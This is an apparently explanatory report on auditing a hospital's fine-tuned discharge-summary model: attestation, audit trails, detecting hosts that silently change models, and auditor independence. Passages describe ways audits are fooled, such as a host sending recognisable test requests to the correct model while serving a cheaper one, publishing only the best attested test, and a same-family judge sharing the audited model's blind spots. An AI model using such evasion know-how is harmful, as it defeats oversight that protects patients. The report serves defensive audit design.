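AFTUNE would need a change to work in the hospital's case, because it was designed for a customer who supplies the data and knows what they are. Here the firm chose its own clinical notes, so the hospital's auditor would have to obtain a hash of the notes before training and also inspect the notes. Otherwise AFTUNE would prove only that the firm had trained on some unknown collection of text.

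### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

The remaining claim is that a test report came from running the stated weights. An auditor who has the weights can repeat the test with the same prompts and settings, allowing for small differences if the output varies. In the running example, the hospital holds the weights, so its auditor needs no other method. Other methods are useful when the firm will not release its weights, or when the model runs on a host's computers.

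One option is to run the test inside a secure processor area like the one AFTUNE uses. The processor hashes the program as it loads. The program hashes the weights and the test questions, runs the test and hashes the answers. The processor then signs all the hashes with a key that its manufacturer built in, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. A reader can check the signature and compare each hash with the expected one.

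A zero-knowledge proof reaches a similar result through mathematics. Whoever runs the model proves that a particular set of secret weights turned a given input into a given output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost given by Jin and colleagues | Limit on model size |
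|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run in secure hardware | The chip and its manufacturer's keys | Training a small image model took 31 times as long | The whole model must fit in protected memory |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that implements it | Up to 15 minutes for one token from a 13-billion-parameter model | For training large models, confined to LoRA |
| AFTUNE | The chip, and random sampling | 18% to 36% more time to train an 8-billion-parameter model | One block must fit; tested up to 14 billion parameters |

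Proving a 400-token discharge summary at 15 minutes a token would take 100 hours. A hospital could not do that for each patient, but a firm might pay to prove a few disputed outputs. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival to the first two methods, and their figure for secure hardware is based on processors slower than graphics chips. Newer graphics chips with secure modes should narrow the gap where they are available.

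AFTUNE can check individual answers as well as training, but numerical precision matters more for answers. Jin and colleagues found that in the 16-bit format many models use, ordinary rounding differences could be as large as a malicious change that alters the answer. They recommend at least 32-bit precision for these checks, which takes twice the memory of 16-bit.

### Audit trails

None of these techniques records why people made their decisions. If the auditor proves that the firm retrained its model in June and that the new version omits more allergies, the hospital will want to know who approved the new version, what test results they saw and whether anyone objected.

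*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes recording decisions about a model alongside the technical events. When a firm picks a base model, it would record the exact version, its source, the licence and the person responsible. A fine-tuning entry would link the new weights to the version of the dataset used and the approval for using it. Evaluations, approvals and exceptions to the usual rules would each have an entry, with the reason and any conditions.

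One of the paper's scenarios closely resembles the running example. A vendor fine-tunes a model on visit notes and discharge summaries, and a health system uses it to draft notes. Months later, the safety office notices a group of patients whose follow-up was delayed. To find out whether the tool contributed, investigators need to know which version and prompt were active at each visit, how often clinicians accepted the draft with few edits, and what risk assessment preceded the wider rollout. According to the paper, this information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails in many organisations.

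The record should be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not change old ones unnoticed. A common way to achieve this is to include in each entry the hash of the one before:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone at the firm rewrites the June approval, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. The firm owns the log, so it could also recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, it can send the latest hash to the hospital every week. A rewritten log would then not match the hospital's copy, which the firm does not control.

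This protects existing entries, but it doesn't force anyone to make an entry or stop an employee from permanently recording a false reason for an approval.

### What a perfect record can leave out

An omitted penicillin allergy could still harm the hospital's patient even if the software firm uses everything described here and every check passes. The hashes could match, a lineage test could confirm the base model, AFTUNE could verify every block of the training, and a secure processor could sign a test report that shows no missing allergies in 500 summaries.

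A signed test result can be accurate but come from the wrong test. If all 500 test records listed allergies in the first line, the result doesn't show whether the tool would catch an allergy that appears on page nine. The training data may also be faulty. Recomputing the training would confirm that the firm used exactly the sample summaries it declared, including those that left out allergies. A signed report can also accurately describe a harmful model. A report of 12 omissions in 500 summaries is evidence that the tool is unsafe, but it won't protect patients if the hospital checks only the signature.

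Selective reporting is harder to spot. The firm could run 20 tests in secure hardware and publish only the attestation for the best one, which would pass every check. A partial remedy is to make the firm record each test in the audit trail before it starts, with the hash of the questions and the pass mark, and to configure the secure processor to run only recorded tests. An abandoned test would then leave an entry with no result, which the auditor could ask about.

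## Studies of whether the deployed model is still the audited one

An honest and complete audit of the hospital's tool in March may no longer describe the tool in September. The firm may have retrained the model on newer notes or quantized it to run on cheaper computers. The hospital may have rewritten the prompt, relaxed a filter or moved the model to a hosting provider. Even if the tool is unchanged, doctors may have started using it in a way the auditor never tested, such as deciding from its summaries who needs an early follow-up appointment.

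The hospital's IT department might update the inference engine, the software that runs the weights, without thinking of this as a change to the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of such engines, warns that a model that behaves safely during development may behave differently, and possibly unsafely, on an engine built for speed. Compression can also break a model, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized models in public registries that do not work.

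A hospital that holds the weights can compare hashes to see whether the file has changed. If it rents access from a host instead, it receives only text, and most of the research is about this case.

### Comparing hosts with the published weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a host and to a copy of the published weights that they ran themselves. They collected about ten answers per prompt from each source and scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character. They then calculated

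D = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

where S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. If the host runs the reference model, answers from different sources should be as similar as answers from the same source, so D should be close to zero. To find out how far D strays from zero by chance, they recalculated it many times with both sets of answers drawn from the reference model. In trials with known changes, such as quantization, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%.

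In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each of which was one of four Meta Llama models offered by one of nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's reference weights, including all of Perplexity's. On one task, Perplexity's version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though that is a different company's model. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and say that no host saw the results before publication.

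A host can fail this test without cheating if it limits the model's choice of words, penalises repetition or adds its own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined tests whose alarm thresholds allow for such settings. With 200 requests, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the later one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected a host that answered 10% of requests with a different model.

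The method in *API-TAIL* scores how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer. It then corrects for any shift common to all the answers, since a host's settings usually affect them all alike, and counts the answers that still score as very unlikely. On 26 ordinary endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. It caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions, for under $0.16 per audit. But in one condition, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught none. A host could easily make that substitution by accident if it left an old version running on some machines. Compression can also be hard to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether a model's output reveals 4-bit quantization depends on the model and the prompts.

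### Companies that host Kimi

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host of the company's Kimi models to test how the host handles tool calls, which are structured instructions to another program. The hospital's model would make a tool call to look up a patient's record. The table gives the share of tool calls in a valid format on 15 November 2025 for a selection of hosts that offered both of the models tested.

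| Host | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A good result with one model is evidently a poor guide to how the same host will run another. Moonshot also measured how closely each host matched Moonshot's own service in deciding when to call a tool. For each model, two hosts fell below the pass mark.

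These faults are weak evidence that anyone swapped the weights. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference engines, had similar faults in the same tests, and Moonshot AI advises hosts to update their software and force the output into a valid format. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of early complaints to wrong settings and calls the differences between hosts "widespread". Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so its figures deserve some caution. It has published the test program and half of the requests, so outsiders can check its work.

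*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host could recognise likely test requests and send them to the correct model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one. An auditor working for the hospital can make test requests harder to recognise by making them look like the hospital's ordinary work.

Faults can also be intermittent, for example if only some of a host's machines have the wrong settings. Wu and colleagues compared seven ways of reaching hosted DeepSeek models. Each one's deviation from the reference had little relation to its score on a short science test, but where the worst deviations were large, success on long computing tasks fell as the model did more of them. Seven cases can only suggest a pattern, but they are a reason to spread a test over several days.

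### How often hosted models change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour over more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which made up most of the sample. When they asked some of the companies about the changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

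The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, ranging from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes instead happened independently and at the same rate everywhere, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance (e^(−0.86)) of going a full year without one, so most annual audits would be out of date before the next one. The method can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model APIs, reveal next-token probabilities. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore uses prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model starts giving the same answer every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. One change matched a notice from Together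 AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Customers who missed the notice would have kept requesting the old model by name while receiving one they had never tested.

### Three fairness audits in 13 months

These studies detect changes in a model's output, but an auditor needs to know whether the audit's conclusions still hold. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. The models decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Each comparison used the same pitch and varied only the founder's gender, origin and university.

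The main bias favored founders from elite universities, who received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, but its size and form changed. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

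Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. Its preference for elite founders had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The overall pattern of its biases had changed significantly, although no single bias had changed significantly under the strictest test. Facchini repeated each 2026 run only once, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. Claude's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks.

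Facchini distinguishes two causes of such changes. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for instance by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider withdraws the model or uses its name for a different one. The effect on GPT-4.1 could have come from either, because an outsider sees only the output.

In the paper's theory of "evidence anchoring", how long audit evidence lasts depends on where the audited property resides and who controls changes to the model. A whole class of models seems to share the preference for elite founders, probably because they learned from similar text. But evidence of that preference applies to one model on one date, and if another company controls the model, the evidence can expire without the user noticing. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can illustrate it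 but are not an independent test.

The providers' stated notice periods for changing or retiring a model ranged from zero to six months, and none of their contracts guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the six their policies promised. Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models, promised two to three weeks, or three days if it redirected a model's name to another model. New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

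### Stored weights and rented ones

The study excludes open-weight models that the deployer runs itself. If the firm can't update the tool remotely, a hospital that runs the firm's weights on its own computers decides when they change, so it largely controls when its evidence goes out of date. Some evidence will still go out of date because the hospital will treat new kinds of patients and prescribe new drugs.

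If the hospital rents the same model from a host, the host can change the settings, the precision or the model itself. But unlike a customer of a closed model, the hospital can ask the firm for a copy of the weights to use as a reference. *DiFR* (2025) discusses a stricter comparison in which the host and the auditor use the same random seed, so their answers should match almost token for token. If the host withdraws the model, the hospital can move the weights to another host and keep much of its evidence. The contract should fix the version and precision, and require the host to give notice of any change and label every response with the version that produced it.

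### When to audit again

Facchini recommends tying new audits to changes in the model rather than to a fixed interval. For the hospital's tool, such a rule could have three levels. A full audit would repeat every step. A partial test would run a set of patient records through the complete tool and add tests of whatever changed. A change that can't affect the summaries would need only a dated entry in the audit trail.

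| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New base model, merging, or retraining outside the plan the auditor examined | Full audit |
| New purpose, such as ranking emergency patients | Full audit |
| Retraining within that plan | Partial test, plus inspection of the new notes |
| Quantization or pruning | Partial test |
| New prompt, search tool or filter setting | Partial test |
| New host or inference engine | Partial test, plus comparison with a reference copy |
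| Unexplained change at the host | Immediate partial test, then a full audit if the host can't identify the model |
| Injury or near miss | Partial test aimed at the fault |
| A year with none of these | Partial test on recent records |
| Identical files and software moved to an identical computer | Record only |
| New user accounts | Record only |

Suppose the partial test uses 500 records that contain allergies, and the audited claim is that at least 99% of summaries list every allergy in the record. If no more than one summary fails, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the claim still holds. Two failures would leave the result uncertain. The auditor should then test a larger sample before reporting a problem, because even a tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within the claim, would fail at least twice in about 71% of such tests.

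The auditor should compare each new version with the last fully audited version. If each version only has to be nearly as good as the one before, small losses could add up to a large one. Some of the records should also be new each time, and the firm should not see them in advance, or it could tune the tool to pass.

### The cost of repeated audits

A hospital can avoid most of the cost of auditing a tool after every change by matching the test to the change. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a full audit costs €60,000 and the tool changes 42 times in a year: four planned retrainings, six new prompts or filter settings, two engine updates and 30 minor changes that need only a record. Full audits of all 42 changes would cost €2.52 million. Under the rule above, the hospital would need only 12 partial tests. If a clinician takes three minutes to check each summary, 500 summaries take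 25 hours. At €100 an hour, plus €1,500 of technical work, each test costs €4,000, and the 12 cost €48,000. If the firm and the hospital combined the changes into four releases a year, the cost would fall to €16,000.

In the two studies by Chauvin and colleagues, checking a host hourly costs an estimated $0.14 and $0.52 per endpoint per year, under different price assumptions. Running Moonshot's full set of six tests is far more expensive because it takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. The hospital can use the cheap check to decide when to run a partial test, but not to replace one, because a change in the reply to "x" doesn't show how the model handles allergies.

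The objection is still reasonable for small hospitals and urgent repairs. The firm could run the common part of each partial test once for all its customers, and each hospital would then test its own prompts and records. If a security flaw needs fixing today, the hospital should install the fix and test afterwards, with staff checking allergies by hand in the meantime. A rule that delayed such fixes could do more harm than the changes it was meant to catch.

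### How an incident reaches the developer

When a doctor finds that an allergy is missing, the hospital can report it to the firm, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will require the hospital to report it if the tool presents a risk. That duty does not extend to telling the base model's developer, so a firm that finds the same mistake in the base model would be reporting it voluntarily, to a company with which it may have no contract. A firm that started from a repackager's copy might not know whom to contact.

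The firm also can't forward the patient's record, so it would have to write an artificial one that triggers the same fault. It would then send this with the hash of the weights, the prompt, the settings, the engine version and the number of failures in repeated runs. Without these details, the developer could not tell a flaw in its model from a mistake by the firm or a host.

Informal reporting can work, as it did with Kimi. Users complained about poor results, Moonshot investigated, and it now gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before release. But those users knew they were using Kimi. A doctor who sees only the firm's product name would not know which developer to tell.

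A correction may also fail to reach everyone who needs it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes tool-calling faults in Kimi K2 and advises users to choose copies with chat templates updated after a particular date. (A chat template converts a conversation into the format the model expects.) Anyone with an earlier copy would keep the old template until they replaced it.

Correcting the weights is harder still, because the developer can't trace or change the copies people hold, and the flawed weights remain in fine-tuned and merged models under other names. If the developer released a corrected base model, the firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and, under the rule above, pay for a full audit.

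Users may therefore have good reasons to keep an old version. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that older open-weight models stayed in use after newer ones appeared. They suggest that customers treat a version as a stable baseline once it has passed their own tests. The data come from a service run by the researchers' own company and may not represent the whole market, but the explanation fits the hospital's position well.

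The developer can publish a signed warning that lists the hashes of the affected files instead of issuing a recall. The firm knows who its customers are, so it can then tell each hospital to stop using the affected version. The contract should set a deadline for that notice and name someone at the hospital with the authority to switch the tool off.

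## What independence means and why it should affect credibility

An audit depends on judgements about which records to test, which settings to use and which failures count. Whoever makes those judgements may gain or lose by the result. A favourable report is weaker evidence if its author benefits from a favourable result, because that author would have been more likely to write it even if the tool were faulty.

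Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 clinical tools are faulty. An auditor with nothing at stake passes 95% of the sound tools and 20% of the faulty ones, so 725 tools pass and 60 of them, or 8%, are faulty. A second auditor, who gains from passing tools, passes 98% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones, so 866 tools pass and 180 of them, or 21%, are faulty. The second auditor's approval is still some evidence that a tool is sound, because it lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to 21%. When the second auditor fails a tool, the finding is at least as credible as the first auditor's, since about 90% of the tools the second auditor fails are faulty, compared with 87% for the first.

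This can happen without anyone lying. A firm that finds 12 omissions in 500 summaries might look at the 12 again and decide that four of the allergies were too mild to mention. It is less likely to recheck the other 488 with the same care. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, made the related complaint that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Readers can't tell from incentives alone how far to discount such results, so the next section covers field studies of the incentives' effect.

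### Each party's incentives

The developer, the firm and the hospital all have reasons to prefer particular findings, and the reasons change once a patient is harmed.

| Party | Finding it would like before the sale | Finding it would like after an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The base model is safe to build on | The fine-tuning or the hospital's set-up caused the omission |
| Software firm | The tool is ready for clinical use | The base model caused it, or doctors misused the tool |
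| Hospital | The tool it has chosen is good enough | The tool failed, and the doctors' review was reasonable |

The developer and the firm have opposite incentives when they choose prompts and settings, and an auditor may share the incentives of whichever company pays. Replacing the developer's auditor with the firm's could therefore reverse the bias without removing it. In the earlier comparison, the base model omitted the allergy from 5 summaries and the adapted model omitted it from 30. If the firm's auditor ran the base model with an unsuitable prompt, the base model might omit the allergy from 20 summaries instead of 5, and the firm would look much less responsible for the adapted model's 30 omissions.

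The hospital has bought the tool, trained its staff and perhaps promised savings, so its managers may want an approval as much as the firm does, even if the hospital seems neutral between the two companies.

An auditor should therefore be independent of whoever gains from the particular claim being audited, not just of the developer. The developer gains most from the claim that the base model reports allergies reliably, and a biased finding there could mislead everyone who builds on the model. The firm gains from the claim that fine-tuning did no damage, and the hospital from the claim that doctors catch most omissions. In a dispute about where a flaw arose, the auditor should be independent of all three.

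### Grading independence on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an auditor's independence three grades, each from 0 to 3, rather than a yes or no. They wrote the scheme for AI agents that act with little supervision, but it can also apply to a tool that drafts letters.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the audited system share | What protects the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
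| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | The same model family and version, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | Nothing, because the evidence is the system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the system can't edit but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records that expose any later change |
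| 3 | Someone other than the audited party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component, and separate access to the data | Records made inside attested hardware, or with a proof of the computation |

Suppose the firm hires an outside company, which scores the summaries with an older version of the audited model and relies on logs that the firm could edit. The audit gets a 2 for the outside company, a 1 for the scoring method and a 1 for the logs. If pharmacists check the summaries against the original records instead, the scoring grade rises to 3, because a person shares none of the model's components. Signing the logs and depositing their hashes with an outsider would raise the log grade to 2.

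When a party won't disclose which model it used, the middle grade can't exceed 1. This cap could apply often, because many published models lack reliable information about which models they were derived from.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an EU notified body grade 3 for control, which looks generous. A state authorises and supervises the body, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it, so the definition of grade 2 fits at least as well.

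The evidence grade concerns who could have altered a record, so an incomplete record can still score well. For example, a signed copy of the first eight pages of a patient's file would get a high grade even if an allergy were listed on page nine. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it excluded.

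### The weakest-link rule

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades because, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue, someone who wants an undeserved approval needs to defeat only one safeguard. A captured auditor can sign anything, an auditor with the same blind spots will miss the same faults, and falsified evidence can support any conclusion. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get an overall grade of 0 if it used the audited model to review that model's own account of its work.

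The main objection is that strength on one axis can compensate for weakness on another, as Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations illustrate. They estimated the chance that an audit would find and report a fault the audited system had missed, and took the lowest estimate across four kinds of fault. An internal team graded 1, 3 and 3 scored 51.6%, while an audit graded 2 on every axis scored 45.8%, even though the rule ranks that audit higher. An audit graded 3, 3 and 1 has the same overall grade as the internal team but scored zero, because editable logs can hide some faults completely.

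These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, so they don't estimate how real audits perform. Choosing other values wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because nothing makes a 2 for control equivalent to a 2 for evidence. But averaging the grades would be worse than taking the lowest. Across all 64 combinations, the average overstated the worst-case result in 92.2% of cases and the minimum in 26.6%. The best solution is to publish all three grades and use the lowest to decide what to improve next.

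### Reviewers that fail together

The middle axis rests on a model from reliability engineering, where two backup pumps are of little use if they share a power supply that fails. Let γ be the probability that a fault defeats both reviewers for a shared reason. If that doesn't happen, each reviewer misses the fault separately with probability q. The overall miss rate of each reviewer is

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

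and the probability that both miss is

γ + (1 − γ)q²

In an invented example, two reviewers share a blind spot that hides 30% of faults from both (γ = 0.3), and each independently misses 20% of the rest (q = 0.2). Each reviewer then misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44% of faults, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04, or 32.8%, are missed by both. Two reviewers with the same 44% miss rate whose misses were fully independent would both miss only 0.44², or 19.4%.

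The difference matters most for faults the first reviewer missed. A connected second reviewer would catch about 25% of them, and an unconnected one 56%. Adding more reviewers with the same weakness hardly helps, because three together would still miss 30.6% of all faults, and no number of them could bring that below 30%.

In the hospital's case, the first reviewer is the model that writes the summary, since it has the first chance to notice the allergy. The second is an automated judge. Suppose the judge comes from the same model family and the patient's record lists "rash after co-amoxiclav", a drug that contains a penicillin. If neither model learned this, the first leaves the allergy out and the judge marks the summary as complete. Another judge from the same family may well agree, and the report would then describe two confirmations of a summary that omits the allergy.

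To check for this kind of overlap, an auditor needs faults that someone has identified without using either model. Pharmacists could mark every omission in a large set of the model's summaries, and the auditor could separately delete allergies at random from good summaries. If the judge detects 90% of the deletions but only 50% of the model's own omissions, the two models probably tend to miss the same errors. But the records behind those omissions may simply be harder, so the auditor should compare the result with that of a judge from another model family.

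Using a different model family reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected. Some cases are difficult for everyone, so the 19.4% figure is an ideal that real reviewers may not reach.

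The 30% limit is also an assumption of the model. If faults vary in difficulty and each can be found by at least some reviewers, adding reviewers keeps helping. Tests with only two reviewers can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers would need panels of three or more.

A pharmacist or a simple program that compares each summary with the hospital's coded allergy list would avoid the language model's blind spots. The program still needs its own access to the data. If it reads the record through the tool's search function and that function omits a page, the program and the model will both miss whatever was on it.

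### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

The standard remedies for biased auditors come from accounting and similar fields, and *Frontier AI Auditing* adapts them to AI. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they own. Auditors should keep audits separate from consulting, publish their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between an auditing organisation and a company it audits. The paper considers a company's internal audit team not independent enough on its own.

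Auditors should also avoid depending on one client for too much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. At the prices invented earlier, a full audit and a year of partial tests of the hospital's tool would cost €108,000. That is 5.4% of the income of an auditor with €2 million in annual fees, but 18% for a specialist with €600,000. The limit could therefore exclude small auditors who know the subject well. The paper questions whether these percentages suit frontier AI, where there are few potential clients.

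An auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, but even an auditor on a fixed fee hopes to be hired again. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a speaker's more direct solution, that "auditees can pay but not select". The firm could pay into a fund, for instance, and an association of hospitals could choose the auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating who pays from who evaluates as part of financial independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulators, industry levies and business customers as other possible sources of money, but recommends more research before choosing among them. An insurer, for example, has good reason to want an accurate audit if it would have to pay for a missed allergy.

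Money is only one way to influence an auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer can undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluator's access, notes or records too tightly. It suggests rotating evaluators, since people who return to the same company year after year may become too familiar with it.

UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* shows what these rules can look like when the client pays. According to the document, the school's fees do not depend on favourable findings, and its assessors fix the clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before they see any output. The client can correct factual errors but cannot control the ratings. These safeguards would be a sensible minimum for an audit of the firm's tool, though the client could still choose not to hire the assessors again the following year.

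### AEF-1

In December 2025, a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its main requirements:

- The evaluator can put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internals.
- There is enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results.
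- There is enough time for a thorough assessment.
- The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* adds that AEF-1 also forbids payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence.

The conditions help in reading a report on the hospital's tool. If the firm allowed the auditor only one afternoon and 100 prompts, the audit would fall short of them even if the firm paid nothing and had no say in the conclusions. But AEF-1 concerns a single evaluation, so it doesn't cover whether the auditor could repeat the work next year if whoever supplied the computers declined to supply them again.

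### Who controls the means of testing

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design (what to test and how to score it) from control over its infrastructure (the computers, model access, data and funding). Their framework also covers the terms of access, whether the evaluation is adequate for its purpose, and whether the evaluator can publish and continue without someone else's approval.

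They applied it to 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025, two of which assessed existing evaluations or research without running any models. The table gives five of the results.

| Project | Control over design | Control over infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, speech recognition | Ugandan organisation | The same organisation, with a foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti, opinions in tweets | South African universities | The same universities, with their own computers and paid cloud services | High |
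| Uhura, science and truthfulness questions | African research community | OpenAI and Anthropic, with free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
| Kenya's part in joint tests of AI agents | Shared | The lead institutes | Minimal |
| Kenya's part in joint multilingual tests | Singapore led | Singapore | None documented |

Evaluators who controlled only the design were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The result also depends on how they code resources. They treat a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource and a company's credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. A foundation can also decline to renew a grant, though it usually has less interest in how a particular model scores.

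In another project, a Spanish team tested a fetal ultrasound model on scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but the analysis took place in Spain. It ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so the African hospitals were clearly not excluded from the analysis because they lacked expensive hardware. The hospital in the running example could be in a similar position if it supplied the patient records while the firm ran the model and set the scoring rules.

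To check whether the pattern was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya built ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented model runs in any of the exercises. The records don't show whether the two countries wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise in other work.

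The division of labour may have made some errors harder to correct. In the third exercise, automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, and generally most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system. The hospital's pharmacists might notice that a judge misinterprets local abbreviations, but they could not correct the judge if the firm ran it.

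### What open weights change

Auditors often need the developer's permission to test a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that evaluators who want access to future models may feel pressure to avoid findings that upset a developer. Open weights remove much of this pressure, because an auditor can publish an unfavourable result about the hospital's base model and keep testing the downloaded copy.

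Anyone who downloads a model still needs computers, staff and a suitable test. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight models, yet Kenya worked on outputs that Singapore had produced. The hospital's 8-billion-parameter model can run on one good graphics card, but Llama 3.1 405B, which the institutes tested in their first exercise, takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. That requires at least 11 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed to process text.

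Auditors who can't afford this may accept free computing from the developer or a company that sells access to its models. They may also need the developer's training data or unpublished test results, or hope for early access to its next model. Any of these would give the developer some influence again. A report on an open model should therefore disclose who supplied the computing, data and money. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), similarly proposes that evaluators flag potential conflicts of interest when they report results.

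The firm has most of the influence over an audit of the adapted model because it holds the fine-tuning data and hasn't published the weights. Independence from the developer doesn't protect the auditor if the firm can end the audit after an unwelcome question. The hospital can reduce this risk by writing a right of access into the purchase contract, before it depends on the tool.

### Objections to relying on outsiders

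The firm's engineers know things about a system they built that an outsider may never discover, such as which notes they removed, which training runs failed and which abbreviations caused trouble. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, presents outside assessment as something that can complement internal work. The best arrangement uses both. The engineers should explain the system, hand over their own tests and correct factual mistakes. Someone else should decide which tests count and write the conclusion, because the engineers' knowledge doesn't reduce their interest in the result.

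Outside audits also cost more, and a small firm might reasonably prefer to spend €60,000 on better training data. If 40 hospitals bought the same tool and shared the cost, each would pay €1,500 for the common part of the audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled industry fund for general-purpose models, using as its guide Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which are associated with early steam boiler safety. Even without a fund, the firm can make some inexpensive improvements without hiring anyone, such as using a judge from another model family and sending hashes of its logs to the hospital.

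These replies don't work for every product. For a tool that only sorts meeting notes, an internal test may be enough. The hospital should reserve the most independent audits for claims that patients' safety depends on.

Strict rules could also exclude the people best qualified to find problems. Many experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialist evaluation organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time. It proposes letting a recent employee do narrow technical work as a subcontractor under a lead auditor who has no stake in the company, but recognises that the lead could be a figurehead while the subcontractor does all the real work. The audit report should therefore state who designed the tests, who ran them and who could overrule whom.

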